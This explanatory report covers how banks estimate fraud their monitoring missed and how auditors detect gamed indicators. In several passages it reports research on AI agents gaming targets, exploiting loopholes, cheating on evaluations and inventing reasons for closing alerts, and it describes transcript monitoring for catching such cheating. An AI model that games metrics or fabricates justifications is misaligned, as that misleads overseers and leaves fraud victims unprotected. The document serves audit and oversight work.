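The percentages from the experiments are a poor guide to how often an agent would game its metrics at a bank. Li and colleagues tested two scenarios with nearly the same task, checking whether experimental data met a statistical standard and reporting the result. Agents committed violations in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission and in 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. Since the setting can change the rate that much, nobody can infer the rate for an alert queue from a test about sales quotas or computer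 code. The researchers also designed each scenario so that honest work would miss the target, whereas an agent at a bank can often meet its targets honestly, particularly if most alerts are harmless.

Some differences between coding and alert work make gaming harder in alert work, and others make it easier. A coding agent usually sees at once whether its program passes the tests, and it can often edit the files that matter. A bank can hide the indicators from its agent and deny it access to the records behind them, which removes the shortcuts that Atinafu and Cohen observed. But the agent must still be able to close alerts, because that is its job. A faulty program also tends to fail when someone uses it, whereas a wrongly closed money-laundering alert may never prompt a complaint.

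Asking the agent to review its own decisions would probably be less effective at catching alerts closed too readily than at catching forged records. In Li and colleagues' tests, the models that committed violations later identified between 61% and 96% of them as unethical. Liu and colleagues' model flagged only 37% of its own loopholes, which complied with the letter of the rules. Closing an alert too readily, for a reason that might be true, is more like using a loophole than forging a record.

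Instructions can greatly reduce gaming when the shortcut is known in advance. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told agents not to record invalid sales, the rate fell almost to zero. In the data-entry task, the researchers let agents skip work they couldn't do. Grok then invented answers in 7% of runs, and every other model did so in fewer than 3%. A bank could similarly let its agent leave an alert undecided and pass it to a person. That would take more staff time, and the benefit would last only until managers set a target for reducing the number of undecided alerts.

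## How can a bank estimate the fraud its system missed?

To measure the fraud its system missed, a bank has to check items it would normally leave alone. There are usually too many to check them all, so the bank checks a random sample and estimates how much fraud the rest contain.

### Sampling below the threshold

Below-threshold testing, which banks also call below-the-line testing, has five steps:

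1. The bank lists every alert group from a chosen period that scored too low to reach an investigator, including any that software closed.
2. It divides the list into bands by score, because groups just under the threshold are more likely to be suspicious than groups far below it.
3. It decides how many groups to review in each band, then picks them at random.
4. Investigators review each sampled group as a full case, ideally without knowing its score.
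5. The bank multiplies the share of reportable groups in each band by the size of the band, and adds the results.

Suppose a bank has 40,000 unreviewed groups and samples 500 of them:

| Band | Groups | Sampled | Reportable | Rate | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 10,000 | 200 | 80 | 40% | 4,000 |
| Far below it | 30,000 | 300 | 6 | 2% | 600 |
| Total | 40,000 | 500 | 86 | | 4,600 |

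The bank has to calculate an estimate for each band separately before adding them together. Across the whole sample, 86 of 500 groups were reportable, or 17.2%, and applying that rate to all 40,000 groups would give 6,880. That is too high because the upper band supplied 40% of the sample but holds only 25% of the groups. Applying the upper band's reportable rate of 40% to all the groups would give 16,000, an even larger overestimate, so the yields of 38% to 45% just below Bank of America's threshold cannot be extended to lower scores.

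Another random sample would have given a slightly different answer. For a band with N groups, n sampled and a reportable share p, the variance of the estimate is N² × p × (1 − p) ÷ n. This gives 120,000 for the upper band and 58,800 for the lower one. The standard error is the square root of their sum, about 423, so the 95% interval is

4,600 ± 1.96 × 423

or roughly 3,800 to 5,400. This formula is rough when the count is as small as six. An exact calculation for the lower band alone gives a rate between about 0.7% and 4.3%, or 220 to 1,300 groups, which would raise the top of the overall interval a little.

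If investigators found another 4,000 reportable groups above the threshold in the same period, the system caught 4,000 of about 8,600, a detection rate of 47%. The test also shows that lowering the threshold to include the upper band would take 10,000 more investigations and produce about 4,000 more reports. Including the lower band as well would take another 30,000 investigations and produce only 600 more reports.

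The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's bank supervisor, found that banks there commonly use this kind of test. Its *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024) lists it alongside above-the-line testing, which looks at alerts just over the threshold. If almost none of these alerts are suspicious, the bank may be able to raise the threshold. The banks reviewed their monitoring systems every 12 to 24 months, and some did so sooner after an event such as a surge in alerts.

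The same sampling works for alerts that software closes. One Hong Kong bank used a machine-learning model to score its alerts and closed the low-risk ones automatically. Staff checked samples of the closed alerts, and the bank tracked the percentage wrongly closed. At Community Federal Savings Bank, the OCC found that some of the automatically closed alerts should have been reviewed further (Willkie, 2026).

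A below-threshold sample leaves out activity that scored high enough but was never investigated. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026), a law firm's summary, this was part of the problem at Bank of America, which had too few investigators for the cases already open. A bank with a backlog needs to sample the backlog too. A below-threshold sample also leaves out transactions that never entered the monitoring system, like most of TD Bank's.

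### What zero findings prove

Suppose the 300 groups from the lower band had contained nothing reportable. If the true rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the band is reportable. In a band of 30,000 groups, that could still mean up to about 300 missed groups. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1%, investigators would have to review 2,995 groups and find none reportable.

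Card payments are harder to test this way because so few are fraudulent. *How we built it*, by Stripe, a payment company that sells fraud detection to online shops, puts fraud at about 1 in 1,000 payments. The rate is lower among payments that a system approves. The bank in the base case approved 995,000 payments in May, of which 300 were fraudulent. A random sample of 1,000 approved payments would contain no fraud about three times in four. From a sample with no fraud, the bank could conclude only that it had missed fewer than about 3,000 frauds, ten times the true number.

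The bank can learn more from the same effort by sampling mostly from the higher-scoring approved payments and less from the rest. It also has to find out what happened in each sampled case. An analyst can often judge from an account's history whether its activity is suspicious, but a card payment may look normal until the cardholder disputes it, so a useful test of payments usually includes calling the customer.

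### Releasing blocked payments at random

Blocked payments lack labels showing whether they were fraud. A bank can get some of these labels by randomly letting through a few payments its system would otherwise block and waiting to see which ones customers report as fraud.

Suppose the bank blocks 2,000 payments and gives each a 5% chance of release. It releases 100, and 75 turn out to be legitimate. At a 5% chance, each released payment represents 20 blocked ones, so the bank estimates 75 × 20, or 1,500, wrongful blocks. The 95% interval is about 1,330 to 1,670. A payment with a release chance of π gets a weight of 1 ÷ π. The estimated number of wrongful blocks is the sum of the weights of the released payments that turn out to be legitimate.

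In a talk recorded in 2018, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explains that Stripe needed this method to retrain its models. A year after training its first model, Stripe trained another with the same method and the same amount of data, and the new model performed much worse. Changes in criminals' behaviour could not account for such a large drop. The first model had been blocking fraud, so the second had no outcomes from those payments to learn from. With random release, Stripe counts each released payment 20 times in training to represent the payments it blocked.

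A uniform 5% chance wastes money on obvious fraud. If a payment scores 100 out of 100, the bank learns little by releasing it, while a payment just above the threshold could easily be legitimate. Stripe therefore made the chance of release fall as the score rose. Manapat works through a small example in which the threshold is 50 and the outcomes of four payments are known. Two scored below 50, so each has a weight of 1, and one of them was fraudulent. The others scored above 50 and got through by random release. One was a fraud with a release chance of 0.20 and a weight of 5, and the other was legitimate with a weight of 4. The four payments are enough to estimate the effect of three different thresholds:

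| Block payments scoring above | Weight blocked | Fraudulent weight blocked | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 100% |
| 50 | 9 | 5 | 56% | 83% |
| 62 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 83% |

Four payments are too few to set a threshold, but the calculation is the same for millions. The company can also test any number of new models on the same records, whereas an ordinary live trial compares only the models included in it.

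High weights can make the results unstable. A payment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of release counted as 10,000 payments, so when Stripe first tracked its precision and detection rate over a moving 90-day window, the estimates jumped sharply whenever such a payment entered or left the window. Stripe also had to release related payments together. A fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, and these attempts are not independent, so Manapat recommends allowing or blocking the whole checkout session.

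More recently, ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms*, a newsletter article based on Stripe's public material, says that the company has developed its own techniques for estimating what would have happened to blocked payments, but doesn't describe them. Stripe claims that it wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. If fraud is also 0.1% of payments, a million payments would include about 999 wrongful blocks and at most 1,000 correct ones, so about half of all blocks, or more, would be wrong. Both percentages are rounded, and they may not cover the same payments.

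### Why random release does not find missed fraud

A random release includes only payments that scored above the threshold, so it can't reveal fraud among the payments the system approved. It therefore corrects only the count of caught fraud in the detection rate. In the base case, the bank would still calculate a rate of 79.5% instead of 70%, because it would not count the missed frauds that nobody reported.

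Manapat's larger example has the same limitation. A system processes a million payments and would normally block 100,000 of them. It releases 5,000 of those, and 4,000 prove fraudulent, so an estimated 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. Customers dispute 10,000 of the approved payments, which gives a detection rate of 80,000 ÷ 90,000, or 89%. If customers dispute only half of the frauds that the system approves, it actually approved 20,000 frauds and its detection rate is 80%.

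Unreported fraud also makes the bank overcount wrongful blocks. In the example with 100 released payments, the bank treats 75 as legitimate because nobody complained. If victims report only 80% of the fraud among released payments, about 31 of the 100 were fraudulent instead of 25, and the number of wrongful blocks is about 1,375 instead of 1,500. The bank also has to wait for complaints to arrive, for which Stripe allowed 60 days.

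### The cost of letting fraud through

Releasing the 100 payments let through 25 frauds of $200 each, so the estimate cost the bank or its customers $5,000. The bank can reduce this cost by giving higher-scoring payments a smaller chance of release. Suppose 1,500 of the 2,000 blocked payments scored just above the threshold and contain 100 frauds, while the other 500 scored much higher and contain 400. If the bank randomly released 90 payments from the lower-scoring group (a 6% chance for each) and 10 from the higher-scoring group (2%), it would expect to let through 14 frauds, costing $2,800. The estimate would also be slightly more precise.

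Manapat imagines a risk team that budgets $10,000 a month for fraud it lets through on purpose. A fixed budget is sensible, but it covers only losses that the company agrees to bear. If a bank releases a payment it knows looks suspicious, and the payment turns out to be an authorised scam, the customer may lose their savings. The bank should at least promise to refund every victim of a payment it released for a test. Some payments are unsuitable for testing, however useful the information would be. For example, a bank may not release a payment to a sanctioned company.

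Random approval can also harm borrowers. Chien and colleagues found that a simulated lender became more accurate when it randomly approved 1% of the applicants it would otherwise have refused, but they warn that the practice may be unethical because a borrower who can't repay ends up with a worse credit record. A lender can reduce the harm by offering smaller loans, although repayment of a small loan is weaker evidence that the borrower would repay a large one.

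Instead of releasing blocked payments to test whether they were fraudulent, a bank can often contact a random sample of the customers affected. A cardholder can confirm a purchase they recognise, and no money is at risk if they don't recognise it. This is less reliable for authorised scams, because a victim who still believes the scammer will say the payment is genuine.

### Random checks as a condition for automation

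Deng's August 2026 framework lets a bank automate a decision only if recent random audits support it. The bank audits each item with a fixed, known probability, and someone determines whether the audited items were fraudulent. The bank audits automatic approvals to find missed fraud and automatic blocks to find wrongful ones. It can use an audit's result only after the label delay has passed.

For each possible threshold, the bank compares the audit results with a risk limit that it has set in advance. It may automate only if

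U + L × g ≤ α

where α is the highest error rate that the bank will accept, g is the average age of the audits, and L is the most that the risk could have risen in each period since then. U is an upper bound on the error rate during the audited period. With k errors in n audits, it is the value above k ÷ n that satisfies

n × [q log(q ÷ U) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − U))] = log(1 ÷ δ)

where q = k ÷ n and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. If the audits find no errors, this reduces to the formula used above for 300 clean reviews. For a single test at 95% confidence and a limit of 2%, the bank would need 149 clean audits. If it reserves half the limit for a possible rise in risk, it needs 299.

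In one of Deng's test cases, a bank wants to automatically approve payments scoring up to 0.0373 if no more than 2% of them are fraudulent. It has audited 6,643 such payments and found 85 frauds, a rate of 1.28%. U is 1.906%, higher than an ordinary 95% bound of about 1.5%, because Deng allows for the many thresholds and periods that the bank will test. Under the rule, the bank may automate if the risk is stable. But the audits are 15 days old on average, so the margin below 2% disappears if the risk could have risen by more than about 0.006 percentage points a day.

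Of that day's 3,267 payments, 2,777 were approved automatically and 490 went to analysts. Staff also audited 308 of the automatic approvals, which brought the number of reviews to 798, or 24% of all payments. Fraud among the automatic approvals later proved to be 1.48%, within the limit.

Deng tested the framework on three public datasets, taking the transactions in chronological order. The test sets held 334,125 online payments from IEEE-CIS, 140,021 European card payments from ULB-Worldline (which covers two days), and 13,123 Bitcoin transactions from Elliptic++ (which researchers have labelled as lawful or illicit). Labels arrived three periods late, where a period was a day for IEEE-CIS, an hour for ULB-Worldline and one of the dataset's time steps for Elliptic++.

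| | IEEE-CIS | ULB-Worldline | Elliptic++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit rate | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Limit on fraud among automatic approvals | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Actual fraud among them | 1.38% | 0.013% | 1.93% |
| Decisions automated, assuming stable risk | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| Items that a person reviewed | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Decisions automated if risk could rise each period by 2.5% of the limit | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |

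Average fraud stayed within the limits, but some individual periods exceeded them. On Elliptic++, the observed error rate exceeded its limit in about a fifth of cases, with approvals and blocks in each period counted as separate cases. The guarantee applies to the underlying risk, so the observed rate can still exceed the limit by chance in some periods.

Increasing the audit rate sometimes reduced the share of payments that people had to review. On the IEEE-CIS dataset, people reviewed 27.0% of payments when the audit rate was 5%, and 23.2% when it was 10%. With too few audits, the bank lacks the evidence to automate decisions and has to send more payments to analysts. Once it has enough evidence, further audits add to the total review work, and at an audit rate of 30% people reviewed 37.6% of payments.

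The weak point is L, the assumed rise in risk, which the bank cannot verify from the labels it has. Deng tried to derive it from the development data, but there were so few audits that the typical upper estimates were 8 to 16 times the risk limit. In a simulation where the risk had risen just above the limit, setting L to the true rise led to wrongful automation in at most about 4% of trials. Setting it to half the true rise raised this to as much as 61%, and setting it to zero raised it to nearly 100%. A manager who wants more automation therefore has a reason to set L low, which is why Deng requires the organisation to choose it before seeing the audit errors.

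These results show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but they don't yet show that it works in a bank. Deng simulated the audits by revealing labels already in the datasets, so the audits included no reviewer errors. Using a simpler model also cut the share of automated decisions on IEEE-CIS from 84.4% to 35.6%. Deng had predicted that assuming a fast rise in risk would stop all automation on a fourth dataset, of synthetic account applications, but the system still automated 99.2% of decisions.

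### Going back over old activity

A look-back applies new rules or a fresh human review to activity the bank has already processed. Regulators often require one after they find a fault. The OCC's 2024 order against Bank of America called for look-back reviews and an independent consultant, according to Vixio's *Latest Payments News*. Mundo Now reports that FinCEN's 2026 order requires the bank to review past transactions with a third party.

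Unlike a sample, a look-back finds the actual cases, so the bank can report them. It can also use any late complaints or police inquiries that have arrived since. However, the number of cases it finds is only a minimum. If the bank in the sampling example lowers its threshold to include the upper band and reruns the period, perfect investigators would find the 4,000 reportable groups there but none of the 600 in the lower band. They would also miss any cases in activity that set off no alert under the new rules.

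A look-back usually comes too late to recover the money, and its reports may have lost much of their value by then. The Treasury said this of Bank of America's late reports, which IBTimes UK describes as of limited use to law enforcement. It makes sense to start with a random sample of everything outside the planned look-back. If the sample finds a substantial amount of fraud, the bank can widen the review before it spends months on the wrong accounts.

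### Running another model in parallel

A bank can have a second model score the same payments without using its scores to decide which ones to approve. Investigators then review the payments that the working system approved but the second model would have flagged. This finds missed fraud directly and limits the extra reviews to payments that the second model rated as risky.

The overlap between the two models may seem to reveal how much fraud both of them missed. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of a later catch carry marks. Suppose the working system flags 700 frauds, the other model flags 600, and 500 are in both groups. If the models make their mistakes independently, the estimated total is

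700 × 600 ÷ 500 = 840

Between them, the two models found 800 of the 1,000 frauds in the base case, so 200 escaped both, but the estimate implies that only 40 did. The formula fails because the models' mistakes are not independent. Two models trained on the same bank's records will tend to miss the same unreported frauds, so the estimate is usually too low. A model from a different supplier, trained on other data, would be a better check.

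Parallel runs also cannot show which model was right about a blocked payment. If the working system blocks a payment that the other model would approve, the bank will not know whether it was fraudulent unless it releases the payment or asks the customer.

Some parallel tests check something narrower than how much fraud a system missed. HKMA used software to rebuild banks' detection rules from their written specifications, then compared the rebuilt rules' alerts with those from the live systems. Most rules worked as intended. A test like this can expose a wrong transaction code or a mistyped threshold, but if the specification overlooks a kind of fraud, both versions will miss it. Stripe compares old and new models before release and tries to keep the share of payments above each shop's blocking threshold stable, according to ByteByteGo. This protects shops from a sudden rise in blocked sales,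 but two models can block the same share of payments and catch very different amounts of fraud.

### When the reviewers are wrong

The sampling calculations treat the reviewer's conclusion as the truth. Reviewers make mistakes, and the 95% interval does not include them. If reviewers recognise a share a of the reportable groups and wrongly report a share b of the harmless ones, the true rate p follows from the observed rate r:

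p = (r − b) ÷ (a − b)

Suppose reviewers in the sampling example recognise 80% of reportable groups and wrongly report 1% of harmless ones. Correcting for these errors raises the estimated rate near the threshold from 40% to about 49%. It lowers the rate far below the threshold from 2% to about 1.3%, because half of the apparent findings there were false alarms. The estimated total rises from 4,600 to about 5,300. If reviewers recognise only 60% of reportable groups, the total is about 7,100, far outside the original interval. A larger sample would narrow the interval but would not correct for the reviewers' errors.

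Review mistakes are common enough to matter. Timothy Loh's *Guidance on combating high-end money laundering*, a law firm's summary of an HKMA review, reports that banks had closed some alerts without sufficient justification. An investigator who closes weak cases every day may be quick to dismiss a sampled group, particularly if it is marked as scoring below the threshold. The bank can mix the sample in with ordinary alerts, have two people review some groups independently, and include old cases with known outcomes to measure how many the reviewers judge correctly. Two reviewers with the same training may still make the same mistake.

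Wrong labels also cause lasting errors when the bank trains a model on them. In an example from Chien and colleagues, 70 of 100 applicants would repay a loan, but the records wrongly show 40% of those 70 as defaults. Only 42 appear to repay, so a lender that requires a repayment chance above 50% refuses the whole group, and retraining won't correct the mistake.

### Rare, large frauds

Random samples measure common problems well but often miss rare ones. If one large scheme accounts for three of the 30,000 groups in the lower band, a random sample of 300 groups will miss all three about 97% of the time. Missing them would hardly change the bank's estimate of the number of missed groups, but its estimate of the money involved could be badly wrong.

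Finding such a scheme causes the opposite problem by inflating the estimate. Each sampled group in the lower band stands for 100 groups. If the six reportable ones average $50,000, the estimate for the band is $30 million. If the sample also includes a group worth $5 million, that group alone adds $500 million. The same thing happens when a bank randomly releases one large fraudulent payment with a high weight.

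Deng's guarantee covers the number of frauds, not their value. Among automatic approvals in the ULB-Worldline data, fraud's share of the money was about three times its share of the payments. A bank could stay within its 0.1% limit every day and still lose a lot of money to a few large frauds.

Look-backs and parallel models may do better, since they can cover every payment, but their rules and training data also draw on few examples of rare fraud. The most practical remedy is for staff to review every item above a chosen amount and sample only the rest. Each large item then has a weight of 1, so it can't distort the estimate. Criminals can stay below that amount by splitting the money, as the buyers of the car auctions' money orders appear to have done, so the bank has to add up related payments before deciding which items are large.

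## How can auditors tell that an indicator is being gamed?

A sample can show that a bank missed more fraud in June than in May, but not why. Customers may have changed their habits (data drift), criminals may have found a new method, a programmer may have made a mistake, or someone may have improved an indicator without improving the fraud control. An auditor has to separate these causes because the remedies differ. A new model may catch a new kind of fraud, but it won't help if managers set its threshold to suit the approval rate.

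The direction of a change helps auditors distinguish gaming from mistakes and drift. Gaming always makes the indicator look better. Mistakes can make it better or worse, and drift usually lowers a detection rate if the bank measures it honestly. Auditors can therefore start with improvements that nobody can trace to better detection.

### Replaying old decisions

An auditor can run the old settings on the new payments to separate the effect of a new setting from that of new fraud. In the worked example, missed fraud rose from 300 in May to 500 in June after managers raised the threshold. The table compares that case with an invented one in which criminals also changed their methods.

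| | Only the threshold changed the result | Criminals also changed methods |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in May | 300 | 300 |
| Missed in June if May's settings had stayed | 300 | 450 |
| Missed in June | 500 | 500 |
| Increase due to different payments | 0 | 150 |
| Increase due to different settings | 200 | 50 |

The auditor has to read the missed cases to tell drift from a new fraud method, because the replay does not distinguish them. If the missed cases share a pattern that was absent in May, such as transfers to newly opened accounts, a new method is likely. If honest payments changed as well, drift is more likely. A mistyped threshold would appear in the replay as a changed setting, so the auditor also needs the record of who approved the change and what they did after learning its effect.

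A replay requires saved copies of the old model, rules and thresholds, and the customer data as it stood on the day. Later information can spoil the test. NIST, the US standards agency, describes AI agents meant to fix software faults that found information about later versions of the code in the project's history. An agent that replays a March alert could see that the bank closed the account in April. Even a careful replay assumes that people would have behaved the same way under the old settings, but a criminal whose payment the bank blocked might have tried again.

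### Signs in the bank's records

Auditors can look for several signs of gaming before they run a special test. Each has innocent explanations.

| Sign | Records needed | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An indicator improves while its counterpart worsens | Both indicators, for the same payments and after the same delay | The mix of customers changed |
| Scores or amounts bunch just below a threshold | Individual scores or amounts, before and after a threshold change | Round prices, or points that come in fixed steps |
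| Outsiders prompt a rising share of cases | The origin of each case and any earlier alerts on the customer | The police opened more inquiries |
| Staff or software close alerts very fast or in identical words | Time stamps, notes and a log of the records opened | Duplicate alerts, standard templates |
| Threshold changes follow staffing or bonus dates | Change log, staff numbers, bonus terms, minutes | The annual review falls in that month |
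| Staff repeat a test until it passes | Every result, including those of abandoned tests | The earlier test contained a mistake |

Auditors can best check a fraud indicator against the figure where any missing fraud would appear. If a lender records 20 fraudulent loans as bad debt, its total credit losses may barely change. But invented borrowers often never make a payment, so the number of loans that default without a single payment is a more sensitive check. If 18 of the 20 loans are of this kind, and the lender normally has 50 such defaults, that number rises by 36%.

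Bunching just below a threshold is easy to measure. Suppose a lender sends applications with a score of 50 or more to an analyst. If 240 applications score either 49 or 50, about 120 should have each score, give or take roughly 8. A split of 160 at 49 and 80 at 50 is far outside that range. The evidence is much stronger if the lender later moves the threshold to 40 and the bunch moves to 39, because a bunch caused by round numbers wouldn't move with the threshold. The auditor then has to find out whether applicants learned what to write or employees edited the forms.

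The Legal 500's article on Bank of America advises banks to treat a high share of cases prompted by outside inquiries, such as subpoenas, as a warning. That share can rise even when outside inquiries don't. If a bank has 300 cases from outside and 900 from its own system, the share is 25%, but if it raises its threshold and its own cases drop to 600, the share becomes 33%. An auditor can learn more by checking what the system did about each customer in the outside cases before the inquiry arrived. An earlier alert that never reached an investigator suggests a problem with the threshold or the queue, while no alert at all suggests a gap in what the system monitors.

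Fast closures are weaker evidence of gaming when software does the work, since an agent like Starling's is always fast. For human analysts, the auditor can compare the time taken with the time needed to open the required records. Identical notes are suspicious mainly when the facts of the cases differ, for example if 40 notes mention a regular salary and 15 of the customers have none.

Auditors also need to compare the timing of threshold changes with what chance would produce. If a bank changed its thresholds 12 times over several years and the changes were spread randomly, four or more would fall in the month before bonuses only about 1.4% of the time. An annual model review in that month would explain the pattern. That explanation would be less convincing if every change in that month reduced the number of alerts, while changes in other months sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced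 it.

Bank of America's repeated test is an example of the last sign, but a bank can also ignore an unfavourable test without repeating it. InvestmentNews reports that Merrill Lynch's analyses had cast doubt on the 20-point threshold since at least April 2020, more than three and a half years before it changed. According to VinciWorks, a compliance-training company, some groups below the threshold had higher estimated yields of suspicious activity reports than groups at or above it. If lower-scoring groups are more suspicious, the points are a poor guide to which groups deserve an investigation, and moving the threshold won't fix that. Small samples can produce such a reversal by chance, so an auditor would want to see it more than once.

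No single sign is enough to show that an indicator is being gamed. Suppose one team in ten games its indicators, and a sign appears in 60% of those teams and 20% of the others. Finding the sign raises the probability of gaming from 10% to 25%. Three such signs raise it to 75%, but only if they are independent, and a single threshold change can produce several at once.

### Planted cases

An auditor can enter fictitious activity that should lead to a report and track how the system handles it. The auditor knows the right answer from the start, which is not the case with real fraud that the system missed.

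Suppose an auditor plants 200 cases. The software sends 130 of them to investigators, who recommend reporting 104. The detection rate is 52%, with a 95% interval of about 45% to 59%. The software missed 70 cases and the investigators missed 26, so better training for investigators would address the smaller problem. To find a gap like TD Bank's, where most transactions never entered the monitoring system, the auditor has to plant the activity at the start, as payments, because cases planted directly in the alert queue test only the investigators.

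The 52% applies only to the patterns the auditor thought of, so it isn't an estimate of the bank's overall detection rate. It is more useful for comparisons over time. If the bank's official detection rate rises from 75% to 85% while the rate for similar planted cases falls from 52% to 40%, the official improvement needs an explanation. The planted cases also have to look real, because investigators will soon recognise customers with no address history. The auditor must remove any reports on planted cases before the bank files them with the Treasury.

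Researchers can test AI agents for cheating by creating tasks that no honest solution can pass, so any agent that passes must have cheated. NIST reports that researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic tried this with common tests, and that some leading models cheated in a majority of cases. More capable models generally cheated more often. A bank could test its own agent with an alert whose account history is deliberately unavailable. The agent should pass the alert to a person. If it closes the alert with a confident explanation instead, it has made up its reasons.

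### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another investigator reassesses a closed alert without seeing the original decision, the score or the name of the person who closed it. Careful people disagree about whether activity is suspicious, so disagreement alone doesn't indicate gaming. The auditor should check whether wrong closures are more common when closing alerts helps an indicator.

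Suppose a bank reports its backlog on the last day of each month. Second reviewers take 200 alerts closed in the middle of the month and find 4 (2%) that deserved a report. Among 200 closed in the final two days, they find 18 (9%). Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 500 comparisons. Differences in the alerts themselves could still explain it, so the auditor should compare alerts of the same type and risk.

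This comparison also reduces the effect of reviewers' mistakes. If the second reviewers recognise only half of all reportable alerts, both rates are too low, but the late closures still look worse. The backlog figure improved because the bank stopped investigating properly, though the result doesn't show whether analysts closed alerts carelessly to meet the deadline or were tired.

### Indicators that the tuning team cannot see

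Auditors can check for gaming with a measurement that the fraud team doesn't see, because the team can't tune the system to it. For example, a bank could show the team the approval rate and the reported fraud rate, while its auditors phone a random sample of customers each month and keep the results to themselves. If the visible indicators improve but the results of the calls don't, the team may have tuned the system to the visible indicators.

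Some gap is normal, because the best of several candidates usually scores highest partly by luck. In the earlier example of twenty sets of rules, a fall from 72.7% to about 70% on hidden data would not be suspicious. A fall to 55% would suggest that the team had chosen rules that suited its own test cases and few others.

In *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) study gaming among organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data. The organiser can't see how each participant works and has to rely on scores. Kim and colleagues propose combining public scores with private or randomised tests, and limiting how much of the results participants see. They also suggest comparing results before and after a rule change. If stricter audits lead to a slightly worse public score but much better real outcomes, the old rules were probably rewarding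 gaming. Their experiments used simulations and a collection of clothing images, not financial data.

Their analysis also shows why heavier penalties can't replace a good audit. In a simplified form, a penalty deters gaming only if it is larger than

G ÷ (d_g − d_h)

where G is the gain from gaming, d_g is the chance that an audit flags someone who games, and d_h is the chance that it flags someone honest. If a manager would gain a $20,000 bonus and the chances are 10% and 2%, the penalty has to exceed $250,000. If the audit improves and catches 50% of gaming, about $42,000 is enough. If it flags both kinds of manager equally often, no penalty works. Kim and colleagues add that severe penalties can discourage useful cooperation. At a bank, for example, teams might stop sharing unusual findings for fear of setting off an audit.

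### Checking an agent's reasons against the records it opened

An AI agent leaves a more detailed record of its work than most employees do. *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes this record, the transcript, as a log of the agent's activity that includes its instructions and its own commentary. The UK's AI Security Institute increasingly uses transcripts alongside success rates, because success rates alone give little information about how an agent reached its results.

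The commentary is the agent's own account, so an auditor should compare it with the bank's access log. If a note gives "transfers consistent with the customer's salary" as the reason for closing an alert, the auditor can check three things:

- whether the agent opened the salary record before it made the decision
- whether that record supports the statement
- whether the statement, if true, is a good enough reason to close the alert

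The access log is less useful if the software gives the agent the whole customer file at the start, because the log will then show that the agent received everything. The auditor can instead change the salary in a copy of the file and run the agent again. If the agent still describes the transfers as consistent with the salary, it probably didn't use the figure.

A large bank has too many transcripts for people to read them all. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, describes how CAISI handled the same problem when it tested AI agents. A language model reads each transcript with a list of the known ways to cheat on that test, including examples of what does and doesn't count. It can also choose an "other" category or mark a solution as unintended. When CAISI searched old logs with this tool, it found agents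 that had obtained the answers and others that had exploited the scoring. People checked every case of successful cheating that the tool reported.

Those checks protect against false accusations but can't reveal what the reviewing model overlooked. A bank that copied the method would also need people to read a random sample of the transcripts the model had passed, just as it has to sample alerts below a threshold. Reading transcripts can also help separate gaming from error. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, it uncovers basic faults in tools and tasks. If an agent closed 500 alerts because its connection to the account database had failed, the bank would need to repair the connection rather than change the agent's incentives.

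An auditor doesn't have to prove that the agent understood it was cheating. NIST defines cheating on a test by what the test's designer intended, because an unintended solution makes the result misleading whatever the model understood.

### Ranking parties without fraud labels

When many organisations or teams work under the same rules, an auditor has to decide which to examine first, usually without reliable examples of past gaming. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) develops a method for making this choice, using US health insurance as an example. The government pays insurers more for patients with more diagnoses, so an insurer can profit by reporting illnesses that patients don't have.

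In their model, each insurer chooses the diagnosis rate d that maximises

R(d) − λ × c(d − d*)

where R is the payment, d* is the true rate, c is the cost of exaggerating, and λ is the insurer's reluctance to game. The auditor sees d but not d*, so it is impossible to calculate λ. Ranking insurers by d can also accuse the wrong one. In an example from the paper, an insurer with a λ of 10 and a true rate of 5% reports 10%, while one with a λ of 30 and a true rate of 12% reports about 14%. The second has the higher reported rate because its patients are sicker, although it exaggerates less.

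Chang and colleagues therefore estimate what each insurer would have reported for the same patients. For patients with a true rate of 5%, the first insurer would report 10% and the second about 6.7%. They prove that this comparison ranks insurers correctly by λ if the model's assumptions hold.

The same adjustment can help a bank compare teams that close alerts. In this invented example, Team A has the higher closure rate only because it receives more low-risk alerts:

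| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk alerts closed | 855 of 900 (95%) | 490 of 500 (98%) |
| High-risk alerts closed | 60 of 100 (60%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| All alerts closed | 91.5% | 89% |
| Closure rate if half the alerts were high-risk | 77.5% | 89% |

The method depends on demanding assumptions. All parties must face the same payments and costs, and exaggeration must become more expensive the more a party exaggerates. The parties must also handle overlapping kinds of patients, and the data must include everything that affects both a patient's choice of insurer and the diagnosis. The method then attributes all remaining differences to gaming. A doctor who is better at finding real diabetes would therefore look like one who invents it. Similarly, Team B might be better at recognising harmless alerts rather than gaming the indicator.

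Chang and colleagues tested several versions of the method on simulated data with 20 parties. When the parties' populations differed greatly, auditing the seven parties that one version ranked highest caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average. A standard method for finding unusual data caught 52%, and choosing at random would catch 35%. When the populations were alike, that version did slightly worse than the standard method. The researchers built the simulation to satisfy their assumptions about the data, so it can't show how the method performs when those assumptions are false.

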